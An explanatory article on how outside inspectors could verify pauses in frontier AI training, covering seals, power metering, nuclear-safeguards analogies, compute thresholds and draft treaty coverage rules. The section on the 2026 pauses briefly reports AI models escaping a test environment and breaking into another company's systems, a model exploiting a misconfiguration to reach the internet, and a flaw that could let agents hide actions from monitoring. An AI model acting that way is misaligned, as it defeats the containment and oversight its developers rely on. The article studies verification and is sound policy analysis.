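# Continuous On-Site Monitoring and Resident Inspectors at AI Data Centers

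## What on-site monitoring of a paused AI developer involves

In on-site monitoring of a paused AI developer, outside inspectors work at the developer's data centers to check that it has stopped the training covered by the pause. A pause is a commitment or legal order to halt specified AI training for a time, while other uses of the same hardware may continue. An inspectorate employs the inspectors and reports whether the developer is complying. At each building, the inspectorate deals with an operator, which may be the developer, a cloud company or a landlord that rents out floor space and power. No country had such an arrangement at the end of 2026. By then OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, had each voluntarily held back some training, but the public largely had to rely on the companies' own statements that they had done so.

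### The hardware

A frontier data center is one that can train the most capable AI models of its day. It is essentially a warehouse of AI chips, which are processors built for AI work, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. The chips sit in tall cabinets called racks. Short, very fast links let dozens of chips in a rack work almost as one processor, and a second network, mostly optical fibre, joins the racks to each other. Developers need both networks because no single chip can hold a frontier model, let alone train one in a reasonable time. The chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which liquid coolant carries away in the newest racks. The capacity of a site's transformers and cooling plant therefore indicates roughly how much computing it can support.

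The calculations from here on use a hypothetical site with 1,400 racks of 72 chips each, or 100,800 chips. Nvidia sells racks in that format, and its Blackwell-generation racks draw about 120 to 140 kilowatts at full load; newer ones draw more. At 130 kilowatts each, the racks need 182 megawatts. Cooling and power-conversion losses add perhaps a fifth, which brings the site to about 220 megawatts. These are planning assumptions, and inspectors would replace them with meter readings as soon as they had any. One rack accounts for about 0.07 percent of the load, which causes a problem discussed below.

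The site is big enough for frontier work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke in a 2024 interview of tens of thousands of chips and a first training phase that can last months, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*.

### Training, inference and the partial pause

A trained model consists of its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its output, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. Training changes these weights, and in its first and longest phase, pretraining, the cluster holds many copies of the model. The chips run a batch of text through the copies, compare the predictions with the real text, and calculate how to change each weight to reduce the error. They then combine these corrections across the cluster and update every copy. They repeat this many thousands of times, and each round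 involves heavy data traffic between racks because all the copies must stay identical.

Inference runs a finished model to produce answers without changing its weights. A working copy of a model may fit in one rack or less, and copies serving different customers have little need to exchange data. The load rises and falls with demand.

If a developer shut the example site down completely, checking would be fairly simple. The load would drop from 220 megawatts to a few megawatts for lighting, security and standby equipment, and an inspector could confirm the shutdown with a meter at the substation and a walk down the aisles. But developers sell inference, and few would volunteer for a pause that cut off every customer. Under a partial pause that allowed inference to continue, the site would still use power and give off heat. Inspectors would then have to establish what kind of work the chips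 were doing, which is much harder to determine from outside the software.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement, counts power metering as ready for coarse detection of large-scale computing. On its own, however, power metering cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy workloads such as climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often it would raise a false alarm. Smaller training runs are also hard to detect. Ansari gives the example of BLOOM, an open language model from 2022 that used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day in training. That is a steady 150 kilowatts, little more than one rack of the example site uses, and too little to notice in the site's total power bill. Even 70 racks, with 5,040 chips, make up only 5 percent of the load, and ordinary swings in customer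 demand could easily hide them.

Reinforcement learning (RL) makes training even harder to distinguish from inference. In this later phase of training, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer's software adjusts the weights to favour what scored well. Producing the attempts is inference, and it can take up much of the computing in a run. An inspector who has established that a rack is generating text still does not know whether the text goes to a customer or back into training. If the pause permits small training runs, someone must also check their size and confirm that several small runs are not parts of one large run.

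### Seals, instruments and people

An inspectorate has three tools, each suited to a different part of the problem. For hardware that is switched off, it can use seals and cameras. Inspectors count the chips, confirm that they have no power, and seal the racks and cable connections so that nobody can restart the chips without leaving a trace. Cameras record the same equipment between visits. As long as the record has no gaps, the inspectorate can rely on the first count without repeating it, which safeguards specialists call continuity of knowledge. The method comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material. Ansari considers the agency's standard right for AI hardware too. Under that standard, tampering must leave evidence but need not be impossible.

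Seals are no use on racks that have to keep serving customers, so the inspectorate needs to monitor them with power meters on individual feeders, devices that measure traffic between racks, and perhaps one day counters inside the chips. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has internal counters for operations and data transfers. Ansari considers these the weakest basis for metering against someone determined to cheat, because their designers intended them for debugging and software on the machine can access them.

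The third tool is the resident inspector, whose permanent place of work is the inspected site. An inspector can ask why a sealed aisle has a new cable, watch a technician replace a failed chip, and compare the operator's work schedule with the activity in the hall. Suppose the developer idles 400 racks of the example site and leaves 1,000 on inference. Seals and cameras then cover the 28,800 idle chips, instruments cover the 72,000 running chips, and the inspectors deal with anything that moves between the two groups. Their concern is unaccounted compute, meaning chip time that the inspectorate cannot match to a permitted use or a verified shutdown.

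### The pauses of 2026

None of these tools was in place when the first pauses began. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped a closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in RL training on the company's latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned RL run remained on hold while smaller training runs and evaluations went ahead. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that work on customer-facing products also continued. OpenAI wrote in September that the pause "did not halt all research".

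Inspectors would have found this pause hard to monitor. OpenAI had halted some training and inference, allowed other training and inference, and was clearing workloads to restart one at a time. In its August post, it did not name any sites, give chip counts, or provide start and end dates for the two weeks. An outsider in one of its data centers would not have known which machines were supposed to be idle.

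The second pause began in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, tightened its network restrictions, and resumed RL training and internal inference on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the company announced the restart on 23 October. Someone relying on OpenAI's public statements could have believed that the pause was still in force for three weeks after it ended.

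Two nonprofits that study AI risk, METR and Redwood Research, did see part of OpenAI's systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses, one of which could have let AI agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that they had not verified the fixes. Their review concerned OpenAI's control over its agents. The published accounts of both pauses rely on OpenAI's word that training had stopped.

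In the most recent case, Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had moved pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and the alignment of its models with human values. He said that no incident had prompted the decision, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei wrote that Anthropic would extend the delay if its safety work fell short, IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reported. There was no running job to switch off, so an inspector would have to confirm that pretraining had not started on clusters that were busy with other work. Mathur also reports that Anthropic has built highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models to make the weights harder to steal, and inspectors would most want access to those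 clusters.

The companies' announcements have some value, since both disclosed delays that put them at a disadvantage. OpenAI described its September pause as having a "real competitive cost" in an essay quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). That disadvantage also gives a company a reason to resume early or define the pause narrowly, especially if it suspects that its rivals have not slowed down. OpenAI complained in the same essay that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. It proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people but, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* pointed out, did not say who would verify them.

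### The letter and the accord

In July, more than 1,200 people at the leading AI laboratories signed a statement entitled "Pacing the Frontier", including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause, backed by a third party, rather than a pause itself.

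Washington's response so far is the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, signed by executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, they pledged to monitor what their systems can do and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. Such an auditor reads policies and tests models, while a data center inspector counts chips and watches power feeds. The embedded evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit to their companies also have a different job from an inspector's.

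Outside evaluators also work on the companies' terms. NPR found that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the company's Astra model but got four. Under the standard SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. No law requires third-party evaluation. If inspectors entered data centers only by invitation, a company could likewise shorten their access in the weeks when it mattered most.

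Amodei has since called for legislation that would let regulators block a training run they consider too dangerous. He calls stopping or pausing AI development in general "both infeasible and undesirable" in the essay quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). His proposal would still create work for inspectors, because a regulator that blocks one run while the company's other machines keep operating has ordered a partial pause and needs a way to check whether the company complies.

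### Checking a company and checking a rival state

Most research on verifying limits to AI assumes a different adversary. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, presents verification technology as a way to enable agreements between "mutually distrustful parties". josefely's *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (2026) surveys methods for verifying a deal between the two governments. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends Plan A, a proposal under which data centers would register and submit to inspection so that neither China nor the United States could break a joint agreement.

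A company under national law lacks the powers a state could use to cheat inspectors. A state controls its own territory, police and courts, so it can refuse entry, build a hidden site on a military base, and order its utilities to falsify their records. A court can order a company to let inspectors in. The company's electricity supplier, landlord and often its chip vendor are subject to the same national laws and keep their own records, and its employees can report it. The company still has an advantage over inspectors because its engineers write the software that runs the machines and know the hardware better than any newly recruited inspector will.

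This difference affects which instruments are good enough. Ansari finds that the mechanisms most needed to verify a treaty are also the least mature. Tamper-resistant metering inside the chip would take an estimated 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough. Cloud companies' billing records already show how many chips a customer used and for how long. Software that classifies workloads from power and network data has recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but under conditions where operators cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to deceive it. Even the easier, domestic tools are mostly unused. Ansari found that regulators in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom rely on the computing figures that developers report.

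*Recent work on AI workload verification*, a summary by David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers down, because the tools that would let them run under supervision are not ready. *How to pace the US frontier*, by AI Futures Project, the research group behind Plan A, argues that the US government could already require American companies to pace development with "essentially no further preparation". These claims are compatible because the first concerns verification between rivals, while the second concerns a government's legal power over companies at home. A government can issue an order quickly without having good technical tools to check compliance, but at home it can compensate with subpoenas, suppliers' records and inspectors who work on site every day.

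Other countries may not believe a national inspectorate, since they have reason to suspect that a government with a stake in its AI industry might overlook a violation. Plan A puts international coordination before serious domestic regulation, but by August 2026 AI Futures Project had come to think that it may be good to start with domestic regulation.

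## How nuclear safeguards track material, and what carries over to AI chips

The IAEA checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. By June 2025 it had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states, according to its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Of these states, 144 also had an additional protocol in force, which lets inspectors visit more places than the basic agreement covers. Inspectors spend only a few days a year at a typical plant and otherwise depend on material accounts, measurements, seals and cameras. That method would transfer well to AI chips that a developer has switched off, but it transfers poorly to chips that are still running.

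### From the design check to the yearly conclusion

The routine starts before a plant handles any material. The state sends the agency the building's design, and inspectors walk through the building to check it against the drawings, because an undisclosed exit would let material bypass every later measurement. According to a tutorial by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear threats, inspectors use this visit to confirm that the design information is correct and complete and that nobody has misused the facility. They repeat the check as the building changes, as they have been doing in Finland while the country builds an underground repository for spent fuel.

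Next, each facility must declare all the nuclear material on its premises by type, quantity, location and physical form, along with any changes since the last report. Krawec (2026) describes this requirement in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, a paper for the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI).

Inspectors then take their own measurements. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, calls this accountancy the agency's basic verification measure and treats seals and cameras as important complements. The sum is the same one a shopkeeper does at stocktaking:

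material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

In a store of whole fuel assemblies, the difference between the records and the physical inventory should be exactly zero, because inspectors are counting objects. The difference is rarely zero at a plant that works with powder, gas or liquid, since scales and samples have errors and some material sticks in the pipes. Analysts have to judge whether the difference is larger than those errors can explain. The IAEA routinely evaluates this for every such plant that holds or processes more than roughly one bomb's worth of material.

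Some later visits are scheduled and others are a surprise, according to an article from Georgia Tech. *The work of nuclear safeguards inspectors*, a page by the Spanish nuclear industry association Foro Nuclear, puts the length of a visit at four to six hours. Inspectors carry up to 15 kilos of instruments, check the agency's cameras, examine the seals for tampering and seal the latest containers.

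About once a year, analysts compare the state's reports with the inspectors' findings and with outside information such as satellite images and trade data. Krawec credits the agency's success to this cross-checking, because a false declaration must match sources the state does not control to escape detection. The agency's conclusions vary in strength. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities in 75 states. For another 61 states with additional protocols, it reached that conclusion only for declared material, because it was still evaluating whether they had any undeclared material or activities. It drew no conclusion for 15 states whose agreements contain an outdated protocol that limits what it can check.

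An AI inspectorate would need similar grades of finding. "No prohibited training took place at the declared sites" is a much weaker finding than "the developer did no prohibited training", and an inspectorate could reach the weaker one long before it had evidence for the stronger.

### Keeping continuity of knowledge

Continuity of knowledge about a cask of spent fuel depends on the seal on its lid, and a camera provides a second record. If the seal breaks by accident, the images may show that nobody went near the cask. In the year to June 2025, the agency approved such a double system of containment and surveillance for a dry storage facility in Brazil.

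The choice of seal affects how soon inspectors learn of a problem. The agency's older passive seals generally had to go back to headquarters for verification, and it is gradually replacing them with a type that inspectors can verify on the spot. It also uses electronic seals, which can record when someone opens them. Instead of sealing every cask in a hall, the agency can install a laser curtain that detects anyone entering the protected area. Five facilities in four states had these curtains by the end of 2024. A laser curtain might also suit a data center aisle where every rack is idle and technicians have no reason to enter.

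Many of the instruments send their data to headquarters or a regional office, which saves inspectors trips to collect it and helps technicians notice early when a device starts to fail. The IAEA reports that its digital cameras, electronic seals and measuring systems exceeded 99.9 percent availability in the year to June 2025, which it attributes to spare components and preventive maintenance. It calculates availability as one minus the number of failures divided by the number of times it used the systems. The figure therefore measures how reliably the equipment works, not how often it would detect cheating. The equipment preserved continuity of knowledge at Ukrainian facilities that inspectors had difficulty reaching during the war.

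Nuclear material is harder to track in transit. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists the ability to maintain continuity of knowledge over transport casks without an inspector present among the agency's top priorities for outside support. An AI inspectorate would face a milder version of this problem whenever an operator sent failed chips away for repair.

### Significant quantities and the time allowed for detection

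The inspection schedule is tied to how much material a bomb requires and how quickly a state could make its components. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough to build a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. The agency sets it at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The timeliness goal is the period within which the agency aims to detect that a state has diverted one significant quantity. It depends on how long the state would need to turn the material into weapon components.

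The goal for highly enriched uranium is one month, according to the IAEA (2026). The agency reminded Iran of this goal in July 2025 because verification of the declared stock was overdue and the agency had lost continuity of knowledge after the military attacks that June. The agency allows a year for low-enriched uranium, which a state would have to enrich further.

The agency also plans its work for each state as a whole. Its analysts map the routes by which the state could obtain material for a bomb and estimate how long each would take. They class a route as near term if it takes two years or less, medium term if it takes between two and five, and long term beyond that. The agency most frequently and intensively checks short routes and those that involve the most sensitive material. When it applied a revised version of this method to 45 states, the better targeting mostly redistributed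 effort, and the expected number of field activities stayed the same or fell in almost all of them.

An AI inspectorate could derive its own deadline the same way, starting from the smallest training run it wants to rule out. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes 10^26 FLOP as the threshold that had emerged for extra scrutiny of a run. The table applies that threshold and one a tenth as large to the hypothetical site of 1,400 racks. It assumes that each chip equals 2.5 H100s, that an H100 can perform 10^15 operations a second, and that training achieves 40 percent of this peak. One H100-equivalent then delivers about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP a day.

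| Chips used for forbidden training | H100-equivalents | Days to reach 10^26 FLOP | Days to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole site (100,800 chips) | 252,000 | 11 | 1.1 |
| The 400 idle racks (28,800 chips) | 72,000 | 40 | 4 |
| 70 racks (5,040 chips) | 12,600 | 230 | 23 |

If the operator restarted the 400 idle racks, inspectors who checked the seals monthly would find out before a run of 10^26 FLOP finished, but they would miss the smaller run, which takes four days. If the operator used the whole site for training, even the larger run would take less than two weeks. Belfield expected regulators to raise the threshold as models grew, which would give inspectors more time. A pause that also covered RL might need a much lower threshold, which would shorten the deadline in proportion. A developer could shorten it further by combining several sites. Periodic visits would be too slow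 for all but the largest runs on a small share of the hardware. For the rest, the inspectorate would need instruments that report continuously and someone close enough to respond.

### The size of the agency's operation

In 2023, IAEA safeguards covered 1,367 nuclear facilities and other locations, which held 235,939 significant quantities of material. The safeguards department had 848 staff, and an undated IAEA brochure gives the core group of inspectors as more than 275. The next table compares the 2023 figures with those the IAEA published for 2018.

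| | 2018 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Verifications in the field | 3,011 | 3,136 |
| Days in the field | 13,612 | 14,302 |
| Seals verified | 24,800 | 26,000 |
| Surveillance cameras | 1,563 | 1,376 |
| Facilities sending data remotely | 137 | 165 |
| Regular safeguards budget (€ million) | 138.6 | 162 |
| Extra contributions (€ million) | 18.9 | 28 |

The agency reported more than 3,000 field verifications at over 1,300 facilities and other locations for 2024. By June 2025 it owned about 55,600 pieces of equipment and other registered items, which had cost more than €259 million.

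In 2023, the IAEA spent about €139,000 and ten and a half days in the field per location, on average. A plant that processes plutonium takes far more effort than a small research store. Permanent posts would use up field time much faster than the average. American regulators keep such posts at reactors, and American and Soviet inspectors once kept them at the gates of missile plants. One post with three eight-hour shifts a day needs 1,095 shifts a year. Keeping a single inspector on duty around the clock at thirteen data centers would take 14,235 shifts, almost as many as the days the IAEA spent in the field worldwide in 2023.

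The IAEA's 2026 priorities document cites a growing workload and strained budgets, with the regular budget paying for inspections while improvements depend increasingly on voluntary contributions. Kristine Madden, an IAEA evaluator, argues in a *Viewpoint* article for World Nuclear News that designers should plan for safeguards before a plant is built, because this makes verification more efficient and reduces the risk of a costly retrofit. AI companies are still building large data centers, so they could include separate power feeds for each hall, camera mounts and a small number of equipment entrances at little extra cost.

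### Chips compared with nuclear material

Chips are easier to account for than most nuclear material because they are separate objects with serial numbers. Inspectors can count them exactly, so weighing errors cannot explain a shortfall. Suppose the operator of the example site starts with 100,800 chips, receives 300 replacements and sends away 290 failed ones. Inspectors should find 100,810. If they find 100,806, four chips are missing, and the serial numbers identify them. Losing four chips also matters far less than losing a few kilograms of plutonium, because four chips cannot train a frontier model. However, the count depends on good records. The IAEA acknowledges that its effectiveness depends largely on the states' own accounting systems, and an operator that loses track of its spare parts would generate false alarms every week.

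But a developer can break a pause without moving any chips. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem at uranium enrichment plants, where an operator could use the same centrifuges to make reactor fuel or bomb material. Counting the centrifuges would not show which one the operator is making, so inspectors measure the product. The United States has given the agency an unattended system that measures the enrichment of the uranium in each cylinder and the mass of uranium-235. Inspectors can also have gas samples analysed at the plant instead of shipping them to a laboratory.

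A running data center resembles the enrichment plant more than the fuel store, but its product has no property like enrichment. An answer to a customer and part of a newly trained model can both leave the building as encrypted network traffic. An inspector who cannot read the traffic has only indirect evidence of what it contains, such as its volume, timing and destination.

Nuclear work also leaves physical traces. The IAEA found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared locations in Iran, which its inspectors had gained access to in 2019 and 2020. Its director general told the agency's board that Iran had tried to sanitize the locations. A training run leaves no such residue on a chip. Once the operator has overwritten the memory, the chip looks like any other used chip. Job logs and saved copies of the weights may survive, but the operator controls them. The electricity supplier's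 meter readings are harder to falsify, but they give much less detail about what the chips were doing.

For this reason, a gap in the record is a bigger problem for an AI inspectorate than for the IAEA. If a seal fails on a cask of spent fuel, inspectors can in principle open the cask and measure the fuel again to confirm that it is all there. If a seal fails on a rack, they can count the chips and find all 72 in place, but they still do not know whether the rack was used for training during the past week. Only a second record covering the same hours, such as readings from a power meter on that rack's feed, could show whether it was. Idle racks therefore need two independent records as a matter of course.

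The IAEA also has more warning than data center inspectors would. A state that diverts nuclear material still has to process it and build a weapon, and even the routes the agency classes as near-term can take up to two years. In a data center that already has the necessary network, an engineer can remotely switch a group of racks from serving customers to training a model in minutes. A resident inspector might notice only a change in the noise of the cooling equipment, if anything.

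The last difference is that people can copy a trained model. A state that surrenders diverted uranium no longer has it, but a developer that completed a forbidden training run could delete the model in front of inspectors and keep another copy on a drive elsewhere. Detection is therefore most useful for enforcing a pause while the run is still going on. If inspectors discovered the run afterwards, the government could still punish the company and prevent further training, but it could not be sure of removing the model.

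### The dispute over an "IAEA for AI"

Several specialists have rejected the nuclear model, including Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, and Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis in *The Nuclear Governance Model Won't Work for AI*, written for the London think tank Chatham House. Krawec, who cites both articles, finds that critics usually argue at the level of whole organisations, pointing to differences in technology, enforceability and the role of states. The objections about enforceability and the role of states are much weaker inside one country, where the inspectorate deals with companies that a court can compel. The objection about technology remains, because chips behave the same way under any legal system.

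Krawec assesses whether AI governance could use something similar to each of 24 IAEA tools, considering technical difficulty, the institutions required, political interest and the time needed. Krawec takes no position on whether the world should have an IAEA for AI. The paper discusses three of the tools in detail. Krawec rates a public database of news, company announcements, patents and chip shipments, modelled on the agency's own collection of open sources, as highly feasible because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Voluntary reporting by developers gets a medium rating because it depends on their willingness.

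A hardware inventory, the tool most relevant to a pause, gets the lowest rating of the three. Developers or data center operators would list their chips, processors, memory, storage, network equipment and cooling systems. Krawec would have them submit the list confidentially, as states do with their declarations to the IAEA. The rating is low because no central body has the power to demand such a list, not because Krawec finds the list itself unworkable. For a domestic pause, this obstacle is smaller than the rating suggests, because a legislature could create that body by statute. Krawec's broader recommendation, to compare open sources and company disclosures with inspection results, needs no treaty either.

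Belfield's case in favour rests on the hardware. Frontier training takes huge, expensive and visible installations, and the chips come from a very concentrated industry. Each type of dual-use equipment that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. Regulators could therefore concentrate on the five to ten largest developers. They could also exert strong pressure by making permission to accumulate advanced chips conditional on accepting oversight. Belfield proposes that national regulators first require usage reports and data center audits, and that an international agency later harmonise and monitor their work.

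These advantages help an inspectorate find the hardware and gain access to it, but they don't help it tell training from inference. Belfield also says the proposals would be much less compelling if more computing power stopped producing better models, if algorithms became significantly more efficient, or if developers could spread training across many locations. Spreading a run over many smaller buildings is the most direct threat to a pause, because inspectors could verify every seal and meter at the largest sites while the forbidden run continued elsewhere.

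## Deciding which sites must be covered to rule out a hidden training run

Before choosing sites, the inspectorate has to decide how large a training run it wants to rule out. It then has to keep the total hardware it cannot account for across all buildings below what such a run needs.

### How much computing can go unwatched

At the rate behind the earlier table of deadlines, one H100-equivalent performs about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second in training. The size of a run is therefore

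total FLOP = H100-equivalents × 4 × 10^14 × 86,400 seconds × days

A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP takes about 145,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days, which would fill roughly 800 of the 1,400 racks at the example site. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes 1,000 H100-equivalents for 29 days, and six of those racks would be enough.

Proposals to limit training differ on which of these runs matter. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four prohibit training above a given size: 10^24 FLOP in one, 10^25 in another and 10^27 in the other two. The table converts such limits into amounts of hardware.

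| Run to rule out (FLOP) | H100-equivalents to finish in 30 days | H100-equivalents to finish in 100 days | 100-day figure as a share of a million-chip fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 960 | 290 | 0.03% |
| 10^25 | 9,600 | 2,900 | 0.3% |
| 10^26 | 96,000 | 29,000 | 2.9% |
| 5 × 10^26 | 480,000 | 145,000 | 14.5% |
| 10^27 | 960,000 | 290,000 | 29% |

The fleet in the last column has a million H100-equivalents, which is large but not extraordinary. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts Google's holdings at around 5 million. If inspectors can account for 99 percent of the million, the remaining 10,000 can perform about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP a day. At that rate, a hidden run would reach 10^24 FLOP in three days, 5 × 10^25 in about 145 days, and 5 × 10^26 in almost four years. Coverage of 99 percent is therefore ample for enforcing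 a ban on the very largest runs, but close to useless for a ban that starts at 10^24 FLOP.

The missing 1 percent could be in known sites rather than a secret building. Spread across four sites the size of the example, it comes to 14 racks per site, which the operator might have left off the inventory or described as serving customers. Each site's main power meter would not reveal them.

A longer pause needs tighter coverage because unaccounted chips have more time to compute. If the inspectorate wants to rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP, it can tolerate 29,000 unaccounted H100-equivalents over 100 days but only about 8,000 over a year. A developer could also do half the run in secret during the pause and the rest openly afterwards, gaining a head start on any rival that had really stopped. To prevent that, the inspectorate would have to set its limit on unaccounted compute well below the size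 of a full run.

### How often inspectors need to look

Visits on a fixed timetable are easy to evade. If inspectors came every Monday, an operator could start a three-day run on Monday evening and finish it on Thursday. Suppose instead that they come at random times, on average λ times a day, so that yesterday's visit tells the operator nothing about when to expect the next. The chance of at least one visit during a run of T days is then

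1 − e^(−λT)

With weekly visits, λ is 1/7. The chance is 99 percent for a 30-day run and 35 percent for a three-day run.

| Length of run | Monthly visits | Weekly visits | Daily visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 10% | 35% | 95% |
| 10 days | 28% | 76% | over 99.9% |
| 30 days | 63% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 100 days | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The 10,000 unaccounted H100-equivalents need three days to perform 10^24 FLOP. Weekly visits would probably miss a run that short, and inspectors would have to come about once a day to be 95 percent sure of arriving during it. At that frequency, it makes more sense to station someone at the site permanently. Weekly visits would also detect longer runs late, because the average wait for the first visit is seven days, by which time a 30-day run is almost a quarter done.

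Spreading a run over more sites shortens it, but the additional inspections limit how much this helps a developer hide it. Ten equal sites could finish in three days what one site does in 30, if communication between them added no delay. But inspectors who visit each site weekly would make ten times as many visits to the group, so the chance that at least one visit falls during the run is still 99 percent. This applies only to sites that inspectors know about and visit.

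All these figures generously assume that inspectors would recognise the run whenever they visited during it. If they recognise it on only half of those visits, the effective visiting rate halves, and the chance of catching the 30-day run falls to 88 percent and the three-day run to 19 percent. An operator could make recognition much less likely by saving the state of the job when inspectors reach the gate, switching the racks to customer work and resuming after they leave. Resident inspectors are already in the building, so the operator gets no such warning, but they still need instruments to tell training from inference.

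### Article V of the draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, has worked out in detail what near-total coverage would require. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a treaty, led by the United States and China, that could halt frontier development for decades. The treaty prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP and more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on existing models. The 10,000 unaccounted-for H100-equivalents would reach the 10^23 limit in seven hours. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring.

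Article V would require each country to bring every "covered chip cluster" into facilities that it has declared to the treaty's technical body and that inspectors can enter. A cluster is covered if its computing capacity or its memory exceeds that of 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together on a job. Three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building qualify. At the example site, a single rack qualifies, with a capacity of 180 H100-equivalents.

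Countries would have 120 days to find these clusters, consolidate them and submit a register. The register would list the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips and describe how they are connected. Countries would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and the technical body would have to approve each move. Broken chips would count as working ones until the technical body certified their destruction. Large data centers could stay where they are, under private ownership. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

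Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 H100s partly because it fits their training limits. They calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Their figures assume 8-bit arithmetic at 50 percent of peak speed, which is about two and a half times the rate used here. At the slower rate, reaching 10^24 would take five years. The limit would also affect few hobbyists, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and very few individuals own that many. They think training on so little hardware probably poses minimal risk, but they rely on a ban on research into better training methods to keep the risk low. A domestic pause that stops training but allows research would lack that safeguard.

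They did not go lower because small clusters are hard to find. They estimate that data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 are probably relatively easy too. They consider it unclear how hard it would be to find those with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. The table lists their timetable for registering clusters alongside the outward signs that Koopmanschap and Barten describe.

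| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Racks at the example site | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | MIRI's target for registering all clusters above this size | Outward signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 556 | 7 hours | Day 1 | Very large cooling plant and power supply |
| 10,000 | 56 | 3 days | Day 1 | Cooling towers or large chillers |
| 1,000 | 6 | 29 days | Day 10 | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel |
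| 100 | Less than 1 | 290 days | Day 100 | None; fits in a 12-meter container |
| 16 | Less than a tenth of 1 | 5 years | Year 2 | None |

The timetable comes from an appendix and contradicts Article V, which allows 120 days for everything. By the appendix's estimates, many countries would miss that deadline for their smallest clusters. A domestic pause of a few months would end before the search was complete. It still makes sense to start with the largest sites, because most chips are in relatively few facilities and those could finish a forbidden run soonest. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a staged search also gives a country more time to hide chips, and a company could use the delay the same way.

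### Finding sites the developer has not declared

Analysts looking for an undeclared data center from above rely mainly on its cooling equipment. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat but can fit into about 2,000 square meters. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. A row of towers beside such a small building is therefore suspicious. Operators of facilities with fewer than 10,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled units like those on supermarkets and offices.

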